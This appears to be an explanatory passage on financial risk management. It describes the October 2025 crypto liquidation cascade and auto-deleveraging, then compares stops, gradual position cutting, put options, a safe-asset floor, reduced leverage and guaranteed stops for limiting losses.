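### Forced liquidations in October 2025

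An investor who borrows money may have to sell at a level that someone else sets. On a cryptocurrency exchange, a trader puts up collateral to hold a larger position. If the collateral falls below the required minimum, the exchange liquidates the position. At tenfold leverage, this happens after the price falls by somewhat less than 10%. Unlike a stop, a liquidation protects the exchange and other traders, and the trader can't cancel it without adding collateral.

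On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell 14%, from about $122,000 to about $105,000, and many smaller cryptocurrencies fell much further. The data company CoinGlass recorded more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. Nearly $17 billion of the positions were bets on rising prices. These totals measure the size of the positions closed, not their owners' losses.

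When liquidated traders' collateral doesn't cover their losses, some exchanges close other traders' winning positions to balance the books, a procedure called auto-deleveraging. Someone who had hedged one cryptocurrency by betting against another could have that profitable bet closed while still holding the first in a falling market.

On Binance, the largest exchange, some tokens that traders had used as collateral also fell briefly to far below their price elsewhere, which triggered more liquidations. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation. As at Long-Term Capital Management, whether a borrower could keep its positions depended partly on a price that existed only briefly in a thin market.

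These events are good evidence that leverage can turn bad news into forced selling on a large scale. We can learn little from them about stops that traders choose themselves, because the published totals count only liquidations. A trader with tenfold leverage and a stop at −5% could have sold before the exchange liquidated the position, if the stop worked, but that sale would still have added to the pressure on prices. Bitcoin was back at about $115,000 by the following Monday. This partial recovery is what we would expect after forced selling, though milder statements about the tariffs may explain some of it.

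### Alternatives to a stop

Suppose an owner has $100 million of their own money and wants to lose no more than about $20 million over the next year. The asset earns 5% a year more than the safe asset and has a sigma of 16%. The table compares four methods, assuming zero interest rates and no trading costs.

| Method | Expected cost in a year | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Sell everything after a 20% loss | $0.3 million | The sale takes place close to the stop |
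| Cut gradually as the $80 million floor gets closer | More than the stop | No gap is too large for the amount still held |
| Buy a put at 20% below today's price | $0.3–2.0 million | The option's seller can pay |
| Keep $80 million in the safe asset | $4 million | The safe asset keeps its value |

The stop costs little because it has only about a 13% chance of being triggered in the year. This cost estimate assumes that returns are independent. A 20% stop does not protect an owner with a leverage of five, because a 20% fall wipes out all of the owner's capital.

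Cutting a position gradually reduces the damage from a gap if the owner has already sold part of the position after earlier losses. Under the cushion rule with a multiple of five, the owner starts fully invested and can survive one sudden fall of up to 20% without breaching the floor. With a multiple of three, the owner starts with $60 million invested and can survive a fall of 33%. But the owner must keep trading as prices change, which the portfolio insurers could not do. The rule also tends to make the owner sell and buy back repeatedly when the market moves up and down without a trend.

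A put option covers gaps because its payout depends on the final price, whether or not anyone could trade on the way down. If the option's price implies the true volatility of 16%, the put costs $0.5 million and pays back about half of that on average, so its expected cost is almost the same as the stop's. If the price implies a volatility of 20%, the expected cost is $0.9 million, and at 25% it is $2.0 million. The owner pays the extra for someone else to take the risk of a gap. The premium also adds slightly to the maximum loss.

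Investors disagree about whether this protection is worth its price. Taleb has argued that options on extreme events are generally undervalued. In a review of his book, Jorion (2001) calls this "not so clear" and points to academic research finding that option prices imply too much volatility. If Jorion is right, regular buyers of protection lose money on average. Buying it could still be reasonable for an owner who can't afford a gap, just as most people who insure a house expect to pay more than they get back. Because extreme falls are rare, a record in which put buyers lost money may not contain enough of them to settle the question.

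Protection is much more expensive for the owner with a leverage of five, who needs a put close to today's price. A one-year put at 5% below the market costs $4.0 million if its price implies a volatility of 16%, and $5.5 million at 20%. It pays back about $2.6 million on average, so its net cost is $1.4–2.9 million of the $5 million the position is expected to earn. Even with the put, the owner can lose $9–10.5 million, about half of the $20 million of capital.

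Reducing leverage is simpler. If the same owner holds only $25 million of the asset, the expected profit falls from $5 million to $1.25 million a year, but a 20% gap costs $5 million instead of the whole $20 million. This protection doesn't depend on finding a buyer during a crash or on an option seller staying solvent. It also makes a margin call much less likely, so the owner can usually wait to find out what caused the fall.

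For a fee, some brokers sell a guaranteed stop, promising the client the stop price even if the market gaps past it. This works like a put, but it protects the client only if the broker can pay. A broker that has sold many of these guarantees on the same currency could fail in the event they are meant to cover.

The owner can also combine these methods. At a leverage of two, a 20% gap costs 40% of capital, which is painful but survivable, and a 5% stop limits the loss to about 10% of capital in a slower decline. The owner should choose the leverage as if the stop did not exist, because the stop may not reduce the loss in a gap.
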